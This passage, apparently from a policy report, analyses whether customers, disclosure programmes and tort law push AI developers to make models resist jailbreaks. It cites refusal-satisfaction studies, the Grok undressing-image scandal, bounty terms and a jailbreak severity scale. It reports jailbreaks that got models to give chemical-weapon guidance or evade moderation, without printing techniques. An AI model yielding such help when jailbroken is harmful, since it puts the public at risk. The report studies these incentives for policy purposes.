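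| Main victims | Often customers, who can complain or leave | Often outsiders | No, customer pressure is weaker |
| Type of harm | Mostly financial | Can include injury and death | No, the economic-loss rule blocks fewer claims |

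## Whether customers and reputation reward resistance

Microsoft improved its software after worms harmed its customers and gave them a reason to switch to competitors. Whether AI developers face similar pressure depends on who is buying. Consumers notice when a model refuses a request, but they rarely learn how well it resists jailbreaks. Companies that offer a chatbot to the public face ridicule when someone gets it to misbehave. Banks, hospitals and government agencies can ask a supplier for evidence that its model resists jailbreaks before they sign a contract.

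Optimists argue that safeguards pay for themselves because customers value trust. If they are right, well-defended models should win customers or sell for more, and a developer whose safeguards fail should lose business for a long time. Pessimists argue that refusals drive customers away faster than jailbreaks do. If so, users should move to laxer models, and developers should loosen their safeguards when customers complain. The evidence mostly favours the pessimists among consumers. The optimists have a better case among business buyers, though not a strong one.

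### Consumers

People dislike refusals. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where visitors send one request to two AI models and vote for the better answer. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, and the rest were losses or ties. Refusals on ethical or safety grounds won 8% of the time, and 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to live prices, won 16% of the time. Visitors therefore seem to object to the reason for a refusal as well as to the missing answer.

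Refusals did only slightly better when the request was clearly harmful, winning 11% of the time on requests that an automated moderation tool had flagged and 7% on the rest. The unflagged requests, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games, made up 70% of the total. Longer refusals did better than shorter ones. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment with 480 participants, found that giving general information without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. A developer can therefore make its safeguards less irritating without removing them.

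These votes matter somewhat commercially, because companies often use the site's rankings to promote their models, as The Decoder reports. A developer whose model refuses less may rise in the rankings. But the site's visitors pay nothing, so their votes can't measure how many customers a developer loses when its model refuses.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, came closer by studying what people did after a refusal. Because a language model's responses vary, it sometimes refuses one user and helps another who asked for almost the same thing. Kireyev used this variation as a natural experiment in public logs of conversations with 15 models. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

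Comparing refused and answered users without adjusting for the type of request would have exaggerated the damage from refusals, because people who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever answer they get. For one model, Koala-13b, Kireyev's adjustment cut the gap from 21 points to 3. Among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo in one dataset, though, 78% of the messages written after a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further.

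Someone who abandons a conversation may return the next day, so Kireyev's figures don't measure how many subscribers a developer loses. They can't be used to test the earlier assumption that one wrongly blocked request in a thousand leads to a cancellation. The logs also come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers.

Some users can switch to another model when one refuses their requests. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Chatbot Arena data to estimate how refusals affect the choice of model. They found that the stricter policies of proprietary models let weaker open-source ones compete for risky requests. Price is another reason to switch. According to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, open-source models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same intelligence.

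Evidence that consumers leave a model because other people can jailbreak it is much harder to find. The two companies whose models Timm and colleagues broke most cheaply in July 2026 had been gaining users quickly, so weak resistance evidently hadn't stopped their growth. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) put Google's Gemini at 25.2% of the chatbot app market in January, up from 14.7% a year earlier. Kantrowitz (2026), using Apptopia's data, reported that Grok had gone from 1.6% to 15.2% of daily US users over the same year. These were earlier versions of both models, and most users had no way of knowing how resistant they were.

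Subscribers run into false positives but seldom suffer from other people's jailbreaks. A more precise classifier lets developers maintain strong resistance while blocking fewer legitimate requests. Subscribers therefore give developers a reason to improve precision, but much less reason to use that improvement to stop more attacks.

### Companies with a public chatbot

A company like DPD has a better reason to care, because its name is on the chatbot that misbehaves. In Tsoy's mathematical model, such companies pass that concern on to the AI provider through the fees they agree to pay. Each client bargains separately with the provider, taking the other clients' deals as given, and the two divide the gain according to their bargaining power.

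Competition makes the clients keen on safety. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly at its rivals' expense. Suppose there are *m* clients, and *γ* measures how similar their products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Tsoy's formulas imply that the fraction of a client's gain that comes out of its rivals' profits is

*γ*(*m* − 1) / (2 + *γ*(*m* − 2))

With five clients and *γ* = 0.5, 57% of a client's gain is a transfer from other companies, but the client counts all of it when deciding how much to invest. If doubling the safety work halves the cost of accidents, each client will aim for about 53% more safety work than would maximise the industry's combined profit. That is still about 3% less than would be best for the market as a whole in this example, because the clients' customers also benefit from lower costs.

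The provider has a different problem. Its safety work helps every client at once, so it has more reason to invest when it has more clients. But it still collects only part of the benefit. Call the provider's bargaining power *φ*, and let *ρ* measure how well its general safety work carries over to each client's product. If clients pay a flat fee and continue to do some safety work of their own, the provider invests this fraction of the best amount:

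*φ*<sup>1/(1 − *ρ*)</sup>

If both numbers are 0.5, the provider does a quarter of the safety work that would be best. Charging by use lowers that share to about 18% in the five-client example, because a fee on every sale costs the client more in lost business than the provider receives. The clients would gain as a group by paying the provider to do more, but each one bargains alone and benefits from the safety work even if others pay for it.

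In Tsoy's model, clients make up the shortfall by adding enough safety work to reach the level they want. The waste is mainly that each client does separately what the provider could have done once for everyone. Clients can top up jailbreak resistance less easily. A parcel company can add a filter to its own chatbot, or restrict it to questions about parcels, and so avoid most of the embarrassment, but neither measure stops an attacker who uses the same AI model through another account.

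The clients in Tsoy's model also know, before agreeing on a fee, how much safety work the provider has done. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) studies what happens when buyers can't see the developer's investment. It covers false answers rather than attacks, but the problem is similar. A developer can't charge more for accuracy that nobody can observe, so in the paper's model only liability gives it a reason to invest. A buyer who fears for its own reputation may check the AI's answers or avoid using it, but neither response rewards the developer for improving the product.

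Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic harm, which is where the interests of clients and the public differ most. DPD wanted a chatbot that would not swear at customers. It would gain almost nothing if an expert needed 20 hours rather than two to get advice on explosives from the chatbot. A developer can therefore use its reputation to sell a well-behaved chatbot to a company like DPD, and may use some of the same methods against more serious misuse. But the client has no reason to pay for resistance that protects only other people.

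Some evidence suggests that businesses avoid the developer with the weakest reputation. Social Media Today, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report from May 2026, describes business interest in Claude and Gemini as rising while Grok lagged well behind in corporate adoption. This is consistent with the view that customers reward resistance, but companies often buy AI models for coding and may simply have preferred the ones that were better at it.

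### Buyers who ask for proof

Regulated companies and governments have the most power to reward jailbreak resistance, because they can require it in their contracts. So far, their best-known demand of a leading developer has been for privacy, and the developer, Anthropic, temporarily weakened one of its safeguards to meet it.

Standard security checks don't show buyers how well a model resists jailbreaks. Many business buyers ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines how the supplier protects its systems and its customers' data, but a developer can do well on that audit and still sell a model that is easy to jailbreak.

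A requirement aimed at resistance could be very effective. In the running example, the developer bears 5% of the harm and spends $4.1 million a year. Suppose a group of banks will buy only from a developer whose model has a level of resistance that takes $21.6 million a year to achieve. Meeting that standard costs another $17.5 million, but it also reduces the developer's own expected losses by $7.8 million, so the contracts need to bring in only $9.7 million of extra profit a year for the spending to pay off. The harm would fall by $156 million, and most of that harm would have been to people other than the banks.

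When banks demand proof of jailbreak resistance, everyone else becomes safer only if the demand covers the model that attackers use. Otherwise, a developer could build a separate, heavily defended service for the banks and leave its public chatbot unchanged. The banks also need a test run by someone the developer didn't choose. They could avoid both problems by requiring the developer's public model to withstand a set number of hours of attack by experts, in tests run by an evaluator the banks choose.

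### The Grok image scandal

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person, sometimes a child, and ask Grok to undress them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of resulting child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

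Users could mostly get these images by asking, without a jailbreak, because xAI had either removed the relevant safeguards or never built them. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025. The scandal is still a useful test of reputation because the conditions made reputational damage especially likely. The images were public, the victims had widespread sympathy, and the product was clearly responsible. If customers didn't punish this failure, they are unlikely to punish a jailbreak that only a few specialists hear about.

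Grok's use rose during the scandal over sexualized images. Apptopia put its share of daily users at 12% in December and 15.2% in January, its highest yet. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) also uses Apptopia data but gives a rise from 14% to 17.8%. The January figures agree if Reuters counts only the three largest chatbots. An analyst at the research firm Emarketer thought the main cause was promotion on X, so the scandal may not have attracted the new users. But it clearly didn't drive away enough people to offset the growth.

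Downloads of the Grok app later fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, after X had limited some functions to paying users, according to Social Media Today. This fits the pessimists' view that restrictions drive away more customers than scandals do. But the change also meant that people who had used those functions for free now had to pay, and curiosity may have made January's downloads unusually high. The figures don't show how much each of these contributed to the drop.

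Investors didn't seem discouraged. On 6 January, xAI (2026) announced that it had raised $20 billion, above its target of $15 billion, though most of the investors had probably decided before the news broke. In February, Musk's space company SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion, but Musk was on both sides of the deal, so the price is weak evidence of what outsiders thought.

The financial damage that did appear came mainly through governments and courts. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus for its public share sale, which warns that inquiries could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". SpaceX had set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit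 Content* (2026). For comparison, Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that the unit containing X and xAI had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026.

xAI did tighten its safeguards, but slowly and incompletely. The curbs stopped Grok's account on X from producing the images, yet Reuters found in early February that the separate chatbot still made them on request. In March, Musk said that anything allowed in an R-rated film was allowed in Grok's image generator, as PC Gamer reports. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit images still on the platform in June. By July, a British member of parliament was asking the High Court to order permanent safeguards, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*.

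The scandal may have had some wider effect on xAI's safety work. Grok 4.5 resisted attacks in biology much better than its predecessor, but it was the cheapest to break of the four models that Timm and colleagues tested in July. Half a year after the scandal, xAI was still behind its main rivals on jailbreak resistance.

### Lasting losses and bad weeks

Reputation can change a developer's budget only if the customers who leave stay away. Suppose the developer in the running example earns $1 billion a year from its customers, and a scandal drives away 2% of them. The developer loses about $400,000 if they come back after a week and $60 million if they stay away for three years.

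Suppose also that such a scandal has a 10% chance of happening each year if the developer spends nothing on resistance, and that this chance falls in proportion to the harm. The three-year loss then adds $6 million to the developer's expected yearly costs, which raises its share of the harm from 5% to 6.5%. Its best spending rises from $4.1 million to $6.1 million, and the harm falls by about $35 million. The one-week loss adds only $40,000 a year, too little to make much difference.

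Lasting damage from a jailbreak is hard to measure through share prices, which reflect what investors expect a company to earn in future. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic were all private companies in January 2026, so they had no daily share price. The listed developers are so large that a jailbreak's effect on their share prices may be undetectable. If a company worth $2 trillion lost $2 billion because of a jailbreak, its shares would fall by 0.1%, far less than they move on an ordinary day. Even for software flaws, Telang and Wattal had to combine many announcements to detect a small average fall in share prices.

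In February 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement showed its new chatbot, Bard, giving a wrong answer about a space telescope. The mistake harmed nobody. Investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which had just shown its own AI search engine. If so, the fall gave Google a reason to compete harder but no particular reason to spend more on safeguards.

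Developers' publicity hints at what they think sells. Anthropic has published the hours that testers spent attacking its classifiers, and OpenAI has published the favourable results of outside red-teaming on GPT-6 Astra. Both companies evidently expect this to impress someone, though the audience may be regulators or future employees as much as customers. In February, only weeks after the scandal over what some of xAI's images showed, an xAI executive told staff in a meeting posted on X that the company had generated 6 billion images in 30 days, six times a figure that Google had recently announced.

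Publishing good test results also takes much less work than achieving them, and a developer can choose which ones to mention. Such publicity is better evidence of demand when the company also gives something up, as Anthropic did with its wide safety margin for Fable 5. The company is unlikely to have annoyed so many users for advertising alone. But it later relaxed both that margin and its data policy. Trust may have helped sell the product, but customers still pushed for fewer restrictions.

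### How to misread the market

Stated preferences are easy to mistake for purchases. People can tell a survey that they want safer AI, or vote against a refusal on Chatbot Arena, without spending any money. Counting the survey answers as purchases can therefore overstate customers' interest in safeguards, while counting the votes can understate it.

Downloads can mislead in a similar way, because most people who try a free app never pay for it. Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* reports a survey of 260,000 Americans in which 0.174% paid for Grok in the second quarter of 2026 and more than 6% paid for ChatGPT. Grok could therefore gain or lose millions of free users with little effect on its subscription income. The survey doesn't show whether the scandal deterred paying customers, which would require a comparable figure from before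 it.

Someone who looked only at the weeks after the scandal could also easily blame it for losses that were already under way. X had 11 million fewer monthly users in Europe by the end of 2025 than six months earlier, a fall of almost 15%, and nearly all of that period came before the scandal. When its rival Threads overtook it on phones in early January, 9to5Mac described the change as mostly a longer-term trend.

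A careful developer's success can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's revenue shows that a company with strict safeguards can sell a great deal, but its customers were also buying one of the most capable models available. They may not have been paying for the safeguards, and Claude might have sold even better with weaker ones.

A fair test would compare customers offered the same model at the same price, with only its resistance to jailbreaks differing. Kireyev could do something like this for refusals because users received them at random. Jailbreak resistance doesn't vary this way, because every customer of a model has the same defences. The nearest substitute would be to check whether, after a published jailbreak, the affected developer's business customers renewed their contracts less often than similar customers of an unaffected rival. Developers have the records for their own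 customers, but outsiders generally don't.

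## Whether outsiders can find out how well safeguards work

Customers, courts and regulators can only respond to failures they know about. In the running example, the developer bears 5% of the harm. This could be, for example, because it pays for a quarter of the harm that people trace to its model, and they trace only a fifth of the total. If they traced two-fifths, the developer's share would double to 10% with no change in the law or in customers' attitudes. The amount it would be best off spending on safeguards would rise from $4.1 million to $10 million, and the harm would fall by $83 million.

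Software buyers can look up known flaws in CVE, a public catalogue. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* points out that AI has no comparable process for jailbreaks. What outsiders learn therefore depends largely on whether people who find jailbreaks have somewhere to report them, and on what they are allowed to say afterwards.

### How researchers report a jailbreak

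Many developers invite outsiders to report security flaws, such as a way to read another customer's data, but usually exclude jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI) either excluded jailbreaks or had no reporting programme. OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude jailbreaks from their general programmes. When OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for AI safety problems in March, it excluded jailbreaks, with case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix. Unlike the other three developers, however, both run separate programmes for some kinds of jailbreak.

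OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first tester to find one prompt that got the model to answer five forbidden biology questions without setting off its moderation system. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000. Testers still have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call for programmes that run all year instead of for a month or two. OpenAI had already made this change for biology a few weeks before their article appeared.

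These rewards are less generous than they look. At the $200 an hour assumed earlier, $25,000 pays for 125 hours of an expert's time. But if 50 testers each spend 40 hours and only the first to succeed is paid, the reward averages $12.50 per hour worked. Someone who sold a jailbreak to a thousand people at $50 each would make $50,000, as much as OpenAI's new reward. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that a lack of legitimate, well-paid channels could tempt malicious researchers to sell on the black market.

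Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons accepts only approved testers, who sign an NDA. Its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is open to anyone and requires no NDA. Researchers in that programme can warn other developers, and can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, but they aren't paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the cyber programme only after the US government reacted to a reported jailbreak.

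They also write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving such weapons. This is slightly overstated for Anthropic, whose security bounty terms, dated May 2026, exclude jailbreaks but give an email address for reporting them. In the same terms, Anthropic promises to reply within three business days and not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. But these promises are about security flaws, and it is unclear whether they also cover someone who emails a jailbreak.

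An address for reporting problems is of little use if nobody answers. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's address for model problems. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply. Google's users can mark an answer as unsafe with a thumbs-down button, but they cannot describe the jailbreak that produced it.

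### What the agreements hide

OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Testers in Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks may not disclose even resolved jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent. In software, by contrast, researchers traditionally waited a few months while the vendor worked on a fix, then published their findings.

A bank choosing between two models therefore can't learn from the testers how many of them broke each model or how long each developer took to respond. Other developers may not find out either, even though a universal jailbreak often works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unclear whether a tester bound by one company's NDA may warn the others. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks researchers to report shared flaws to every affected company, but it applies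 to security flaws in Anthropic's systems, while the stricter agreement covers some of the most dangerous jailbreaks.

Developers also grade the reports themselves, often by rules they don't publish. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers. In its experience, developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it, and don't guarantee to act. A company that advertises how well its model withstood red-teaming has a reason to call a successful attack minor. FAR.AI would probably gain from more outside testing, so it isn't neutral, but the programmes' published terms support much of what it describes.

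### The developers' reasons for secrecy

Developers have a good reason to keep a new jailbreak secret. Until the developer fixes it, anyone who reads a published jailbreak can use it with almost no effort. The model's answers may also be dangerous to publish, and fixing the jailbreak does not remove weapon instructions that people have already copied.

A jailbreak can be unsafe to publish even after it is fixed, because attackers may be able to make it work again with a small change. This justifies keeping prompts and answers confidential for longer than is usual with software flaws, but not hiding that a tester succeeded, how many hours it took or when the developer responded. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that cover full prompts and harmful answers but let researchers inform governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set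 waiting period.

Google says it has no disclosure programme because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Even if Google is right about fixes, customers would benefit from knowing about weaknesses that will last a long time.

OpenAI's rules suggest a more practical concern, which is the work of sorting through reports. They exclude tricks that only get a model to be rude or to repeat what a search engine would find. An open programme could attract thousands of such submissions, and someone would have to read them all to find the few reports that matter.

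### The incentive not to know

A developer may also prefer not to learn of weaknesses in its safeguards. Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that companies with dangerous products often have reasons not to test them or keep records of the risks. In a lawsuit, such records can help victims show that the product caused their injury and that the company knew of the danger. Proof that it knew can also lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish serious misconduct.

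Suppose a researcher emails a developer about a weakness that has a 10% chance of leading to $50 million of harm. The developer could remove the danger for $1 million. If the developer never opens the email, the victims have a 10% chance of winning compensation. If they can show that the developer read the warning and did nothing, their chance rises to 50%, and punitive damages double the award.

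| Developer's choice | Cost of the fix ($ million) | Expected damages ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the email | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Read it and do nothing | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Read it and fix the weakness | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The fix is worth making for society because it costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm. A developer that had read the email would make the fix. But ignoring the email is cheaper than fixing the weakness, so the extra penalty for knowing about a danger gives the developer a reason not to look. If courts treated a delivered warning as one the company knew about, ignoring the email would cost $5 million, and the developer would do best to read it and fix the weakness.

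A developer that tests carefully and repairs what it finds can also use its records in its defence, to show that it took reasonable care. OpenAI has defended itself in court by pointing to its testing. The incentive to stay ignorant of flaws is therefore strongest for a company that doesn't intend to fix many of them.

Making developers pay for harm even if they were careful would solve only part of the problem, according to Ramakrishnan. Victims would still have to show that the model was involved, and evidence of misconduct could still increase the damages. Releasing a model with open weights is riskier, but it can leave less evidence against the developer because the company keeps no logs of how people use the model. Victims of a cyberattack may therefore struggle to prove that the attacker used it.

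There is no direct evidence that any developer has ignored a jailbreak report for legal reasons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill to limit liability for mass harm from AI, though it later backed away. This shows that the company worried about liability but reveals little about how it handles reports. A simpler possible explanation for xAI's silence is that its safety team was tiny at the time.

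Lawsuits can also reveal hidden information. Ramakrishnan notes that victims who have to prove carelessness have a reason to investigate a company's testing and publicise what they find. Several complaints against OpenAI over users' suicides allege that it squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. But these investigations start only after someone has been hurt, and they can't recover the results of tests the company never ran.

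### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

If developers are to publish how serious their jailbreaks are, they need a common way to measure it. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of such a measure, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It worked on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after the government's intervention over Fable 5. The scale covers only cyberattacks and scores a jailbreak on four axes:

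- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or task it works on. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
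- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the resulting level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, but they can't lower it.

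The first axis explains why the jailbreak in Anthropic's Log4Shell example would have been severe in 2021 but gets CJS-0 today. SecurityBrief UK adds that a jailbreak can still count as severe if it substantially reduces the expertise, time or money an attack requires.

The scale makes it harder to dismiss a jailbreak with a vague word such as "minor". An outsider who knows the four scores can dispute any of them. The ban on lowering the level prevents a developer from overruling an embarrassing result at the end of the process.

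But a developer that scores its own jailbreaks can still end the scoring at the start, with a result of zero, by deciding that other tools could have produced the same output. The draft leaves open who does the scoring and who settles disputes. It also attaches no consequences to a high level, such as a deadline for a fix or a duty to tell customers.

A confidential jailbreak scores 0 on discoverability, so an NDA can lower the official severity of the weakness it conceals. This is reasonable if the score is meant to show how urgently a developer must act, since attackers can't use a technique they don't have. But the lower score misleads a buyer judging how well the developer built its safeguards, because secrecy doesn't change the weakness.

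The choice of axes can also change which jailbreaks look serious. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a scale that gives a higher score to a jailbreak that works on many companies' models. The same jailbreak could score lower on Anthropic's scale, because attackers gain little from one model if they can get equal help from others.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a similar rating system, modelled on the standard severity scores for software flaws. The forum is an industry-supported body whose members, according to its executive director (Meserole, 2026), are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A shared scale would make it harder for one company to choose flattering rules, but the members would still be setting the standard for their own products. It would be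 easier to hold them to that standard if someone else did the scoring and published the results.

### What each remedy would reveal

| Remedy | What outsiders would learn | Who would learn it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published grading rules | What a developer counts as serious | Everyone | No results |
| Clearing house | Which jailbreaks exist, how serious they are and how long fixes take | Affected developers and officials, with totals for the public | Developers may not cooperate |
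| Government intake | Which attacks officials can reproduce, and on which models | Mainly officials | The public may see little |
| Grades for companies | How good their policies and testing are | Everyone | No direct measure of resistance |
| Outside tests of models | How easily each model breaks | Everyone | Nothing about real misuse |

Developers could publish their grading rules immediately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the rules to be detailed enough for an expert to predict the grade, and they want appeals to go to an independent specialist. If a company's leaders overruled the specialist, the decision would appear in published statistics. Without such statistics, the public would know the rules but not whether the developer followed them.

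The clearing house would be a third party that takes reports about every developer's models. It would follow the example of CERT/CC, a US centre that has passed on reports of software flaws and coordinated fixes since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak, tell all the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give them a limited time to respond. After that, the finder could publish, and the clearing house would release figures for each model.

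Such a body could weaken the incentive to ignore reports. In the earlier example, the developer would find it much harder to deny that it knew if an independent organisation had recorded the date the report was delivered. But buyers would have to read the body's figures with care, because a model that attracts more testers will have more recorded jailbreaks even if it is harder to break. The time a developer takes to fix jailbreaks may be a fairer comparison.

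A first step is FLARE-AI, a free tool that researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released in July 2026. It sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, but developers don't have to take part. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also share information about threats under an agreement the Forum announced in March 2025, but SpaceXAI, whose Grok model was the cheapest to break in FAR.AI's July test, isn't a member.

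CNAS would give the job to two US government bodies: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported attack, try it on other companies' models, judge its severity and decide what to make public. Officials can handle weapons information that a university or a buyer shouldn't have. Quartz (2026) also reports that Anthropic promised selected government partners more early access to its most capable models. But governments also withhold information. In August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House would not publish its framework for evaluating the abilities of leading models. Reporting attacks to the government could therefore help regulators a great deal while leaving customers and victims uninformed.

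The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has used a panel of outside experts to grade developers since 2024. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. These grades are a poor guide to jailbreak resistance. In FAR.AI's July test, Google's model was far easier to break than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, though all three companies got the same grade. The index is more useful for judging companies' promises. It found that their safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

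Outside tests of the models themselves are more useful to buyers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons, which was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. If each attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of ten would succeed about 13% of the time against Astra and about 44% of the time against Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026, introduced an index that also checks whether models answer harmless requests, so a developer can't get a high score just by refusing everything. The index uses common jailbreak techniques, so it measures resistance to amateurs better than resistance to experts.

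*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that FAR.AI published its ranking with a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use. A court or regulator could compare a badly defended model with that standard and ask its developer why any of those defences were missing.

These tests depend on developers' tolerance, because trying to get harmful answers breaks their usage policies. The tests also can't show how often real attackers succeed. For a closed model, the developer holds the records of what users asked and what the model answered. Outsiders will see those records only if the developer shares them voluntarily or a law or court forces it to.

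## Whether courts make developers pay

Someone harmed because of a jailbreak can sue the developer even if they were never its customer. If the claim succeeds, the developer must pay for some of the loss that the victim would otherwise have borne. Lawsuits can therefore make developers bear more of the harm that their customers have the least reason to care about. In the United States, most of the relevant law is tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongful harm. Judges in each state have developed it case by case, but they have had few chances to apply it to AI. It is especially uncertain how they will treat cases in which a user deliberately bypassed the safeguards.

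### Negligence and the Hand formula

Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The US judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss, a careful person takes the precaution when

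*B* < *PL*

Suppose a classifier for one type of cyberattack costs $2 million a year, including the nuisance to innocent users, and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million loss from 5% to 1%. It prevents $4 million of expected loss a year, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. A second classifier would eliminate the remaining 1% risk for another $2 million a year. Because that prevents only $1 million of expected loss, leaving it out is not negligent, and the developer owes the victims nothing if the attack happens.

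Applying the formula to each extra dollar gives the level of spending that is best for society. In the running example, due care costs $53.2 million a year. A developer that spends $10 million is negligent, because its next dollar would prevent $10 of harm.

Courts rarely have such figures. They generally treat a company's failure to follow industry standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). FAR.AI's minimum standard could gain legal weight this way. But a company can match its competitors and still be careless if the whole industry spends too little. Hand dealt with this in 1932, when he held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios, although the industry had no general custom of carrying them.

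### Strict liability and defective products

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places has to compensate anyone the animal hurts. US courts apply the same rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to add to that list and usually don't apply the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. This second limit may protect developers of open-weight models more than developers of closed ones, who keep control of their models.

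Product liability falls between negligence and strict liability, and the mix varies by state. A plaintiff might argue, for example, that a product was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. But the plaintiff first has to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. Ayanian explains in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically treated software as a service. One exception came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot go ahead.

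### What the victim of a jailbreak has to prove

Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a model and uses its help to shut down a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. The patient sues the developer for negligence. The economic-loss rule, which blocks many claims over software, doesn't apply because the injury is physical.

The patient has to show that the developer owed a duty of care. People and companies generally owe one to anyone they foreseeably put at risk, so it doesn't matter that the patient had no contract with the developer. But courts sometimes decide that a whole class of sellers has no duty to prevent what buyers do. Ramakrishnan cites an example from the American Law Institute's summary of US tort law: car dealers needn't check that their customers have driving licences. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has similarly argued that it could not have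 known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The comparison with car dealers is weak for a closed model. A dealer can't see how the car is used once the customer drives away, whereas the developer receives every request and can refuse the next one. Ramakrishnan considers it indefensible to argue that developers should never be liable for misuse, though he accepts that courts may have to limit the duty in many contexts.

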